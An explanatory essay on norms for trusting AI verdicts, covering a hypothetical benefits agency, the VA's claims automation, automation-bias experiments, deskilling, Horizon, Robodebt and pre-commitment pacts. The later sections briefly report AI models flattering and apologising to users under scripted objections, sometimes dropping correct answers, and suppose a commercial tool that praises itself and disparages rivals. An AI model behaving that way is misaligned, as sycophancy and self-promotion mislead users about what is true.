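# Setting norms for trusting AI judgements before deployment

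## What a norm for trusting AI judgements consists of

A trust norm for AI is a shared rule about which AI verdicts people may rely on, who may rely on them, what evidence that requires, how much weight the verdicts may carry, and when the permission ends. An AI verdict is an AI system's answer to a question of fact, prediction or value, offered as something to believe or act on, such as a diagnosis, a forecast, or a finding that an applicant qualifies for support. Societies have long had such rules for human sources. Courts decide which expert witnesses to admit, and hospitals let junior doctors prescribe some drugs alone and others only with a senior colleague's approval. Many of the equivalent rules for AI systems do not yet exist, and a small literature has developed since 2024 on how far a society can write them before the systems come into use.

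An imaginary benefits agency decides 100,000 disability claims a year. A vendor offers it an AI system that reads each claimant's file and returns a verdict, grant or deny, with a short explanation. The vendor says the system is more accurate than the agency's staff. On a sample of past claims, it matched the decisions of a panel of senior adjudicators 92% of the time, while the staff matched them 85% of the time. If those rates held for the whole caseload, wrong decisions would fall from 15,000 to 8,000 a year. The director must decide whether to buy the system and what examiners should do with its verdicts.

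The closest real counterpart to the imaginary agency's system is Automated Decision Support, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced in December 2021. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, an investigation by a newsroom at Arizona State University, describes how it works. The tool collects a veteran's medical records, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary. It also determines whether the file is ready for a human rater, and orders another medical examination if the evidence seems insufficient. The rater then sets the level of compensation with the summary at hand. The imaginary agency's system goes further by judging whether to grant or deny the claim.

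### Reliance, trust and deference

Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one believes about it. Trust is an attitude, which psychologists commonly define as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, usually because one expects that party to act in a certain way. Deference means letting another's verdict settle or strongly shape one's own judgement because of who or what gave it.

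An examiner in the agency can easily rely on the system without trusting it. She may have watched it misread handwritten notes and think it judges claims worse than her colleagues do, yet sign whatever it returns because she has forty files to clear by evening. Another examiner trusts the system, which he thinks is excellent, but does not rely on it because the agency has not approved it for the type of claim he handles. A third, more careful examiner reads the system's reasons, checks each against the file, finds that they hold, and grants the claim. She has relied on the output but hardly deferred to it, since the evidence in the file would have persuaded her whoever had pointed it out. An examiner defers when he was inclined to grant a claim and changes his mind only because the system's verdict was "deny".

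A rule can directly govern how staff rely on an AI. An agency can forbid them to sign a denial without writing their own reasons, but it cannot order them to disbelieve the AI's output. The public may also learn very little about deference from an official assurance about who decides. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* quotes a VA official, Robert Orifici, telling a House subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim. His statement doesn't establish how independent the employee's judgement is of the machine's summary, which probably depends on how much time the employee has. At the same hearing, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Nikki Budzinski, said the number of claims examiners had been cut by 2,700 since January 2025.

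Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability. Suppose the system is right on 96% of 80,000 claims for physical conditions and 76% of 20,000 psychiatric claims, which averages out to the vendor's 92%. Suppose too that the staff are right 85% of the time on both kinds of claim.

| Who decides | Errors on physical claims | Errors on psychiatric claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide everything | 12,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
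| System decides everything | 3,200 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
| System on physical claims, staff on psychiatric claims | 3,200 | 3,000 | 6,200 |

Trusting the system equally on every case works much better than never trusting it, and trusting it more on the kinds of cases it handles well works better still. To do that, the examiners need its performance broken down by kind of case, but the vendor has supplied only the 92% average.

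### The parts of a trust norm

A usable norm has to specify the domain it covers, the evidence it requires, how much weight the AI's verdict carries, who can override it, who is responsible for errors, and what conditions end the permission. The agency might draft it like this:

| Part | The agency's draft rule |
|---|---|
| Domain | New claims for physical conditions with complete records. No psychiatric claims, no appeals, no withdrawal of a benefit already in payment. |
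| Evidence required | A six-month trial on the agency's own incoming claims. Examiners decide before they see the verdict, and a panel that does not know which decision came from the system judges both. |
| Weight | A "grant" verdict settles the claim after a short check of the file. A "deny" verdict counts as one opinion, and the examiner must find independent grounds for refusing. |
| Override | Any examiner may depart from the verdict with a written reason. The extra time does not count against production targets. |
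| Who answers for errors | The agency answers to the claimant, corrects the decision and pays arrears. The vendor answers to the agency under the contract. |
| What ends the permission | Twelve months pass, the vendor changes the model, or an audit finds more errors than the staff made in any group of conditions. |

The domain covers the kind of act as well as the kind of claim. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review. The department says its staff will always take the decision on the claim. Letting the model select claims but not decide them is a narrower permission than the imaginary vendor wants, but it still burdens the people selected. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews turn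 up a payment error, so most claimants under review go through a process that finds nothing wrong with their payments. The figure describes reviews under the programme and does not show whether the model selects better or worse than officials did.

The vendor's number has obvious gaps as evidence. The vendor chose the sample, the claims were old, and the panel's decisions only stand in for ground truth, meaning an independently known correct answer. A subtler gap is the lack of an agreed measure for judging the tool later, which is now a problem for the VA. Its count of errors in gathering evidence for claims rose from more than 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026, KSL reports, and the share of decisions that senior reviewers sent back rose from about 23% to 35%. The VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors, and its press secretary points out that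 the number of appealed denials quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. More appeals would explain a higher count of errors but not, by themselves, a higher share of decisions sent back. A change in which veterans appeal might explain the higher share.

Nobody outside the VA can settle the dispute, because the published statistics do not separate automated errors from human ones and the VA records these errors only when a veteran appeals. VA officials prefer another measure, accuracy per medical condition in a sample of claims, which was about 94% in April 2026 against a target of 96%. If the department had chosen one measure in advance and processed a group of comparable claims without the tool for a while, the dispute would be settled by now.

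The draft gives "grant" and "deny" different weights because the two mistakes harm different people. A wrongful grant costs taxpayers money, while a wrongful denial can leave a disabled person without an income for the length of an appeal. Philosophers disagree about whether a highly reliable verdict should replace the examiner's reasons or be added to them as one strong reason among others, and the draft adopts a different one of these positions for each outcome.

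Much of the public's acceptance seems to depend on a human being able to override the AI. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 US adults. About 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change them, and only 9% would want such decisions without a doctor's review. But an override has to be usable in practice. Budzinski complained that the VA punishes employees who miss production standards and gives them unreliable tools. Every file an examiner in that position stops to question counts against her, which is why the norm includes a clause about targets.

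Being able to blame an AI adviser can improve officials' decisions or make them worse. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that politicians could cite credible AI advice to deflect blame for controversial decisions, which would free them to do sensible but risky things such as paying for vaccines before the trials are complete. He added that a leader who went against advice that everyone knew to be the best estimate would look much worse if things then went wrong. These incentives are attractive in a pandemic with a proven adviser, but in a benefits office with an unproven one they discourage overrides and let everyone blame someone else. The draft therefore makes the agency answerable to the claimant for any mistake, whatever its source.

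Appeals alone are a poor way to tell when the permission should end, since many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal. Audits can catch errors that appeals miss. The VA's inspector general reported in April that 8,000 automated decisions or letters from the VA's pension service had left out findings in the claimant's favour and contained incomplete summaries of the evidence, FedScoop notes. A vague promise to reconsider is weaker still. The British department has said it would consider alternatives if its model did not perform as expected, but a claimant would want to know what performance it expects.

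### Three meanings of "before deployment"

Settling trust norms "before deployment" may mean settling them before the capability exists, before a developer releases a particular system, or before an institution adopts it.

Before the capability exists, a legislature can decide who has the authority to permit its use, who is responsible for errors, and whether a machine may ever refuse a benefit without a person giving reasons. It can also set up independent bodies to check developers' claims. It cannot set a pass mark, because no one has seen the system's errors. At this stage nobody knows which side of a dispute AI verdicts will favour, and some writers think this makes agreement easier.

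Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, work largely at this stage. They write about future systems that pursue knowledge with little human input, which they want to steer before the practices around them become entrenched. They propose basing trust on three properties that outsiders can verify: demonstrated competence, falsifiability, and conduct that shows intellectual virtues. For the agency, falsifiability might mean that the system must cite the page of the file on which each reason rests, so that an examiner can show when a reason is wrong. The principles are too general for the director to use in deciding whether 76% on psychiatric claims is good enough. All eight authors work at Google, which has a commercial interest in what such standards require.

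Before release, the system exists and outsiders can measure it, though only the developer and its chosen testers have access. A norm at this point can require results for each type of question, an independent tester who picks the sample, and some account of how the developer trained the model. Finnveden (2024), in *Project ideas*, suggests that developers describe their training methods credibly enough for others to look for bias, or have the model attach a long justification to each answer so that its motives matter less. He notes that developers have trade secrets to protect and that people may not believe what they say, so he also wants third-party auditors and protection for whistleblowers. Release tests could have exposed the weakness on psychiatric claims, but they could not show how the system handles this agency's badly scanned records or whether the agency's examiners will still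 read the files in the sixth month.

Those things become known only when an institution is about to adopt the system, or has begun to. The local trial, staffing, targets and audit threshold, which make up most of the agency's draft, belong to this stage. The Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits in the United States, opened a consultation at roughly this point. Its *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026), issued on 14 August, invited outsiders to propose, among other things, governance models that would reconcile fast deployment with accountability and public trust. Respondents had 45 days to reply in no more than six pages.

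Adoption rarely happens on a single date, though. The same agency had begun expanding its use of AI in disability programmes by June 2024, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits*. The VA's tool made nearly 300,000 decisions on claims in 2023 and was making up to 50,000 a month by April 2026. The department plans for it to cover 90% of all claims by the end of 2027. Each extension to a new condition or office is a small adoption, and a norm that applies only at the first purchase would miss nearly all of them.

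### Where the question came from and why it presses now

The question took its present form in January 2024, when Lukas Finnveden published his list of projects for improving how people form beliefs in an age of advanced AI. He credited Shulman with many of the ideas. One group of projects aimed to get AI "used & (appropriately) trusted". The qualifier matters because Finnveden thought people might trust AI too much by default and would need reasons for scepticism. In an interview later that year, Shulman gave the example of a government that asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets an answer that favours OpenAI. Even if the advice is sound, the government has no good way to know that, and Shulman expected that building ways to test such advice would take a lot of work. In August, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden proposed that bodies of different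 political affiliations each verify AI methods, so that as many people as possible have a verifier they can believe.

Both men were thinking mainly about AI systems much more capable than today's and about high-level government decisions. Everyday use of AI has outpaced the norms for trusting it. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the health-policy organisation KFF, found that 32% of US adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year. About 42% of those who used AI for advice on physical health never followed up with a professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health* (2026).

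A Polish survey of 1,000 adults in September 2026 comes closer to measuring reliance. TVN24's *Doktor AI. Już 17 milionów Polaków szuka u niego diagnozy* (2026) reports that 58% had asked AI about their health in the past year. Of these, 14.9% treated the answer as a diagnosis, and more than 8% changed the dose of a medicine or stopped taking it without consulting a doctor. The answers led 13.6% to book an appointment they would not otherwise have made and 7.4% to cancel one. These figures are self-reported and don't show how many of the answers were wrong.

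A benefits agency can run a trial of an AI system, write an override into its procedures and make someone accountable for mistakes. A person who asks a chatbot whether to stop a medicine has no institution to do this for them, so any protection has to come from what the developer and its regulators decided before release, or from the person's existing habits of trust.

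## What happens when people rely on machine judgements too early

Reliance on a system is premature when it begins before there is adequate evidence to justify it in that use. It rarely looks reckless at the time. Suppose the imaginary benefits agency skips its six-month trial and gives the system to every examiner. In the first weeks, examiners check each verdict against the file and find that it nearly always holds up. By the third month, most of them read only the summary. New recruits, who have never decided a claim from the raw records, can't tell when a summary leaves something out. Since nobody decides claims independently, the agency has nothing to compare the system's verdicts with and learns of mistakes only when a claimant appeals. After two years, the agency has let a third of its examiners go. An auditor then discovers that the system handles psychiatric claims badly, but too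 few people are left who could decide those claims themselves.

The evidence for this sequence varies by stage. Experiments show fairly clearly that people stop checking. There is less evidence that they lose skill, and the later stages are easiest to see in the history of particular institutions.

The early successes are usually real, but they reveal little about harder cases. At the agency, an examiner who checks the system's verdicts on her first 25 physical claims will find about one error and reasonably conclude that the tool is good. If she checked 25 psychiatric claims, which the system handles worse, she would find about six. Published comparisons can mislead too. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the belief in medicine that machines are superior to studies that trained a model on one part of a dataset and tested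 it on the rest, sometimes comparing its answers with clinicians' decisions. The paper cites a systematic review which found that only a tiny fraction of the studies claiming a model beat clinicians had a design that could support the claim.

### Why people stop checking

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and overlook evidence that it is wrong. In early experiments with simulated flight tasks, people with an automated aid missed events it failed to flag. They also followed the aid's wrong instructions when reliable instruments contradicted it. Those aids did one narrow job, while a chatbot will answer almost anything in fluent prose.

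Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish this from handing a defined task to a tool such as a calculator. Their experiments used seven puzzles of the kind where a wrong answer comes to mind immediately. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

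The first experiment had 359 participants, recruited through a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked on puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short, confident explanation.

| Condition | Share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
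| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot raised their confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

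The 80% figure partly reflects mistakes participants would have made alone, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. But that can't explain why the group with a faulty chatbot scored 14 points lower than the group with none.

The average result is better than the phrase "cognitive surrender" suggests. If the chatbot is right half the time, the figures in the table average about 51%, which is higher than people managed alone. If people kept behaving the same way, access would help on these puzzles as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. That threshold is low because most people get the puzzles wrong. The agency's staff are right 85% of the time, so if they followed every verdict, the system would have to be right more than 85% of the time to help. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the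 best policy, but their participants deferred almost as readily when the system was inferior.

Telling people to take more care probably won't fix this. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a second experiment in which all 485 participants had the chatbot and half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In a third, participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Incentives and feedback weakened the effect somewhat, but a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy in every condition. Among the 1,372 participants across the three experiments, those who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender. In the first experiment, participants one standard deviation above average in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test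 had much lower odds.

Unlike volunteers solving puzzles, examiners know their field, and their mistakes affect other people. They also work under time pressure and seldom learn whether a decision was right, so their situation is closer to the first two experiments than to the third.

### Explanations and objections as weak checks

A careful user might read the chatbot's reasoning before accepting its answer. Many systems now display a series of steps, or a summary of them, in language that sounds like a person thinking aloud. According to Lack and colleagues, these steps may not correspond to the process that produced the answer, and the user may be seeing a summary written by a smaller model. They also cite evidence that an explanation can increase trust even when its content is random.

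Lack and colleagues argue that the human-like form of visible reasoning makes a system look like something people could defer to, and that people actually defer when they also believe it knows more than they do. Their argument is conceptual, not experimental, and they do not claim that visible reasoning makes people defer more. They recommend discouraging developers from having models give users reasons at all, which seems too strong for the agency's purposes. An examiner can check a reason that cites page 14 of the file by turning to that page, but cannot check a narrative of deliberation this way.

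Users can also object to what a model says. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models respond by giving each one 2,310 scripted objections. The objections contained no new evidence and ranged from mild doubt to "That's completely false." The models agreed with, praised or apologised to the user in 85% of their replies, but kept their original claim in 65%. Even when they apologised outright, they usually kept the claim. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of cases, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

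These were simulated conversations, so they don't show how real users react, but they do suggest that pushing back on an answer is a poor way to test it. If a model says "you're right to question that" and then only repeats its claim, the user may feel that the claim has been checked. Another model might have dropped a correct answer in response to the same objection.

### Losing the skill to check

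Deskilling is the loss of an ability through disuse, and the best-known evidence of it comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI tools can help by marking suspicious tissue on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using such a tool in late 2021. They compared examinations that doctors performed without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after.

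The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All the doctors were experienced, so the study describes a decline in an existing skill. A trainee who has always had the tool may never acquire that skill.

The study was observational, so part of the drop may have come from differences between patients in the two periods or from doctors being busier in the second. It also does not show that patients as a whole were worse off, since the tool may have found more adenomas in the examinations where doctors used it than they missed in the others. The finding matters most when the tool fails or an institution decides to withdraw it, because doctors must then work without it. A norm that lets doctors override the tool also assumes that they can still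 see what it has missed.

Errors are easiest to miss when nothing later reveals them. Lack and colleagues contrast a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end. The owner soon learns how far to trust the prediction because she is there when the machine stops. A patient whose doctor misses an adenoma may learn nothing for years, and an examiner who wrongly refuses a claim may never hear of it again. The Post Office constantly heard about its system's errors but mistook them for theft.

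### The Horizon convictions

From 1999, the British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, across its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to cover any shortfall they were responsible for. Faults in Horizon could show a shortfall when no money was missing. When that happened, the Post Office demanded payment and often prosecuted. It brought many of the cases itself, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

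English law had recently become much more favourable to such prosecutions. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer record was admissible in a criminal trial only if the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office complained that prosecutions might fail on this technical requirement. As Law Gazette recounts, the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69 in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. It was replaced by a common-law presumption, described in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that the computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

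A defendant could rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence needed to do so, such as error logs and records of known bugs. A subpostmaster who knew only that her till didn't match the screen could hardly say which records to ask for. Each guilty plea or conviction at trial also made the system look more reliable to the next court.

Between 1999 and 2015 the courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting based on Horizon data. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) compares this with 90 convictions in the preceding 11 years, so the annual rate rose roughly sixfold. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the presumption, because the law changed at about the same time as Horizon spread through the branches. Still, it should have caused alarm that so many people with clean records had apparently begun stealing when a new computer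 system arrived.

The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, the forensic firm investigating the complaints. It then spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The High Court ruled against the Post Office in December 2019, finding that bugs could have caused the shortfalls. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute on 24 May 2024, 25 years after the first of them.

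Horizon also shows how an institution comes to depend on a system. The Post Office couldn't run its branches without Horizon, and admitting that the system was unreliable would have cast doubt on its accounts, its prosecutions and its contract with Fujitsu. In 2025, more than five years after losing in the High Court, the Post Office was still using a later version of it.

### Where reform of the presumption stands

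The presumption remained in place after the convictions were overturned. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) records that specialists warned a parliamentary committee about it in January 2011, and that others drew up recommendations at the Ministry of Justice's request. The ministry opened its call for evidence in January 2025. The response from PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics, proposed moving the burden of proof to the prosecution and its experts. It also proposed varying scrutiny with the technology, from regulated devices that follow fixed rules, through semi-automated tools, to complex probabilistic systems, which include most current AI.

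Successive governments have resisted requiring prosecutors to prove that computer evidence is reliable. In remarks collected in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, Beeban Kidron, a crossbench peer, quoted ministers from both main parties who gave almost the same reason. They said nearly every criminal case now involves some computer evidence, so having to prove its reliability each time would burden prosecutors and delay trials. This is a fair objection to simply restoring section 69, as peers proposed in February 2026.

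A revised amendment, debated on 10 March, addressed much of it. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Prosecutors would therefore have had to prove reliability only where someone reasonably disputed it. The Conservative peer James Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, said that France, Germany and India are stricter than England and that their criminal courts still function.

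The amendment's sponsor, Shami Chakrabarti, withdrew it after the minister indicated that she would address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts conduct cases. Kidron asked how a defendant could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it. UK Parliament's records show that the Bill had become an Act by 8 May. The next changes to the rules, in the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), date from 29 June and mostly took effect on 5 October. The list of amendments includes nothing on computer evidence. Further rules may follow, but the presumption that helped to convict the subpostmasters still appears to be in force, and it makes no exception for AI.

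Restoring the old law wouldn't be enough either, because a duty to show that a computer works protects a defendant only if someone with the relevant knowledge tests the claim. Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran on branch computers, also had faults, and an independent investigation found a "reasonable likelihood" that it caused shortfalls. Flinders, in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*, describes the case of Patricia Owen, a subpostmaster who denied stealing £6,000 and received a suspended prison sentence in 1998, when section 69 still applied. She died in 2003. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has sent her case to the Court of Appeal. Kevan Jones, who sits in the Lords as Lord Beamish, told the same debate in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the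 appeal.

### Robodebt and the wrong method

Horizon's software was faulty, but Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm with software that worked as intended. From 2015 the government used the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits.

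Averaging fails whenever income is uneven. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000. The government required people in her position to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were several years old.

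Officials had used averaging before, but with more human checking and on a much smaller scale. Automation increased reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The royal commission that investigated the scheme in 2023 found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method had no legal basis. The government did not concede this in court until November 2019. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

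Robodebt would easily have passed a technical test of whether the program carried out its instructions, but checking a few hundred of its debts against real payslips before sending any letters would have stopped it.

### The cost of refusing a better judgement

Caution also harms people, though they are harder to identify. If the vendor's figures are right, the imaginary agency makes almost 600 more wrong decisions each month with its old process than it would with the system, so a six-month trial leads to about 3,500 extra errors. But the trial also reveals the weakness on psychiatric claims, and the agency avoids 1,800 errors a year by keeping those claims with its staff. That makes up for the extra errors in about two years, or sooner if the vendor has exaggerated. A three-year trial would lead to 21,000 extra errors, and the agency might never make up for them.

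In Sweden's MASAI breast screening trial, Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to AI-supported screening, in which AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily mean fewer deaths, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Still, after a result like this, a screening service that kept the old process out of habit would have to justify missing cancers and using more of its radiologists' time.

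People sometimes refuse good machine advice, a tendency that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In one of their tasks, participants used application data to predict how well business students would do, then chose whether to base their bonus on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform people. But the same researchers found in 2018 that people accepted an imperfect model much more readily if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), found that laypeople often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, while experts discounted the advice.

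With current chatbots, too little trust looks like a smaller problem than too much, at least in everyday use. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected only 7.3% of the chatbot's correct answers. People are much more cautious in what they say about AI than in how they use chatbots, as the Gallup survey on AI in medical decisions suggests. However, Shaw and Nave's first experiment gave participants no feedback when the chatbot was wrong, and Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion specifically in people who had seen the machine err. People may therefore trust a system too much while its errors stay hidden, and too little after they notice one. An agency that hides its system's early mistakes to protect public confidence may cause first one problem and then the other.

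### Which part of the norm was missing

In the institutional cases, the people harmed by an error were the least able to prove it. The subpostmaster couldn't inspect Horizon, the welfare recipient had lost her payslips, and a patient cannot know what her doctor missed. The organisations running the systems had, or could have collected, the records that would have revealed the errors, but no rule required them to check.

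| Case | What happened | Missing part of the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Courts accepted the records unless the accused could show a fault, and complaints did not suspend their use | Evidence required; what ends the permission |
| Robodebt | The government treated a crude estimate as a debt and left the recipient to disprove it | Evidence required; weight; who answers for errors |
| Colonoscopy | Doctors' unaided detection fell after the tool arrived | A check that staff can still override the system or work without it |
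| Chatbot puzzles | People gave correct and wrong answers nearly the same weight | Domain and weight, with information on where the system fails |

Horizon suggests that settling such rules early is not enough. England had a norm for trusting computers. Parliament cleared the way for it in 1999, after lobbying by an organisation that expected to benefit and before anyone outside the Post Office and Fujitsu knew much about Horizon's faults. The norm covered every kind of computer, required no evidence in advance and had no expiry date.

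## Why settle the norms before the verdicts are known

The main argument for settling norms for trusting AI early is that, on many questions, nobody yet knows which norms would help their side. The Post Office, by contrast, knew that an easier rule on computer evidence would help it when it complained about England's old one.

Finnveden argues for settling the norms early because, on many controversial questions, people don't yet know which side AI-based methods will support. Until they do, it may be possible to convince both sides that a method is reliable and that everyone would benefit from giving its verdicts significant weight. Once the verdicts are out, people who would have to give up an opinion have a reason to deny that the method is reliable, so agreement may no longer be possible.

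Finnveden calls this period a veil of ignorance, after John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their place in it. Rawls's imaginary veil hides people's own wealth, talents and convictions from them. The period Finnveden describes is real, and the parties know what they want during it but not what the AIs' verdicts will be.

Psychologists have good evidence for the third step. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one that it doesn't. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted. The researchers had varied which method was paired with which result, so the quality of the methods couldn't explain the difference.

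The second step is less secure, because few people can judge an AI method by how it works. Finnveden accepts that people without the technical basics would have to rely on track records or endorsements from people they trust. In his August 2024 essay for Forethought, he gives a different reason why both sides might agree, which is that each expects the method to support its view. People may support a new method as long as they think it will back their current beliefs, and anyone who sincerely holds a belief should expect a reliable method to back it.

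### A bargain that both sides expect to win

Suppose two political parties disagree about whether to reassess disability claimants every year. One thinks reassessment gets people back into work, while the other thinks it only makes sick people poorer. They consider a pact under which an AI tool will study the evidence and its verdict will decide the policy. Each party scores 1 if it gets its policy and 0 if it doesn't.

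Without the tool, each party has a 0.5 chance of winning the political fight. Each believes that it is right and that the tool is good, so each puts its chance of winning with the tool at 0.7. Both expect to gain 0.2 from the pact, so both sign it. But only one of them can win, so their chances must add up to 1. Their estimates add up to 1.4, which means that together they have overestimated their chances by 0.4. The pact is a bet in which each side thinks it has the better odds. Any real gain comes from the country adopting a policy that works, which these numbers leave out because they cover only the chance of winning.

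Once the tool gives its verdict, the losing party gets 0 if it complies. If it persuades the public that the tool is unreliable, it can at best return to the old even contest, worth 0.5. The pact therefore holds only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 0.5, or half of everything at stake. That is a large penalty to impose on a party whose own voters may agree that the tool was wrong.

A small penalty can be worse than none. If the penalty for breaking the pact is 0.2, the loser breaks it anyway and ends up with 0.3, while the winner is back at 0.5. A party that foresees this and thinks it has a 70% chance of winning values the pact at 0.44, so it does better by not signing.

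Giving the verdict less weight makes the pact easier to keep but less attractive to sign. In the second column below, the verdict raises the winner's chance of getting its policy to only 0.7, perhaps because a legislature still has to vote.

| | Verdict decides the policy | Verdict raises the winner's chance to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| What each party expects on signing | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| What the loser gets by complying | 0 | 0.30 |
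| What the loser gets by discrediting the tool | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| What a breach must cost | More than 0.50 | More than 0.20 |

Covering many questions at once also makes it easier to deter a party from discrediting the tool. Suppose the pact covers 20 disputes and one party wins nine of them. If it can discredit the tool only as a whole, it exchanges nine wins for 20 even contests, of which it can expect to win ten, so a penalty worth slightly more than one dispute is enough to deter it. But if it can say that the tool is reliable on the nine and unreliable on the other 11, it keeps its nine wins and can expect to gain another 5.5. The pact therefore has to list the questions it covers before anyone sees an answer.

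To make agreements last, Finnveden suggests having good AI products and organisations running before it is obvious what they will say on controversial topics. People could then go on the record as trusting them. A public record makes a later denial look opportunistic, which makes it more damaging to the person denying and probably less convincing. If a denial restores the old contest only 40% of the time, it is worth 0.2 to the loser instead of 0.5. Politicians often reverse themselves with little damage, though, so a record alone may not be enough. A statute would be harder to escape, and a non-partisan agency of the kind Forethought proposes could make a breach more visible.

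### Reputation and incumbency

Agreement might also be harder later because people will already have habits of trust. A reputation for reliability takes a long time to earn, so Finnveden infers that an institution people will need to trust many years from now should perhaps start building its record immediately, and that whoever fills a niche first may keep a semi-permanent advantage. He also thinks bad judgement may not correct itself, because people who have come to rely on poor sources may lose the ability to recognise better ones. This danger is greatest in fields such as ethics, which have few objective standards that can show people their reasoning is wrong.

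Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) explains how a mediocre tool could stay dominant, a result it calls "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and they come to trust tools that are widely used. A mediocre tool could gain users by arriving before a better one exists, and its owner would have a commercial incentive to let it praise itself and disparage its rivals. The essay also predicts that AI will do more and more of the work of building such tools, so anyone with enough computing power will be able to make a strong one quickly. The hard part will then be getting people to trust the right ones.

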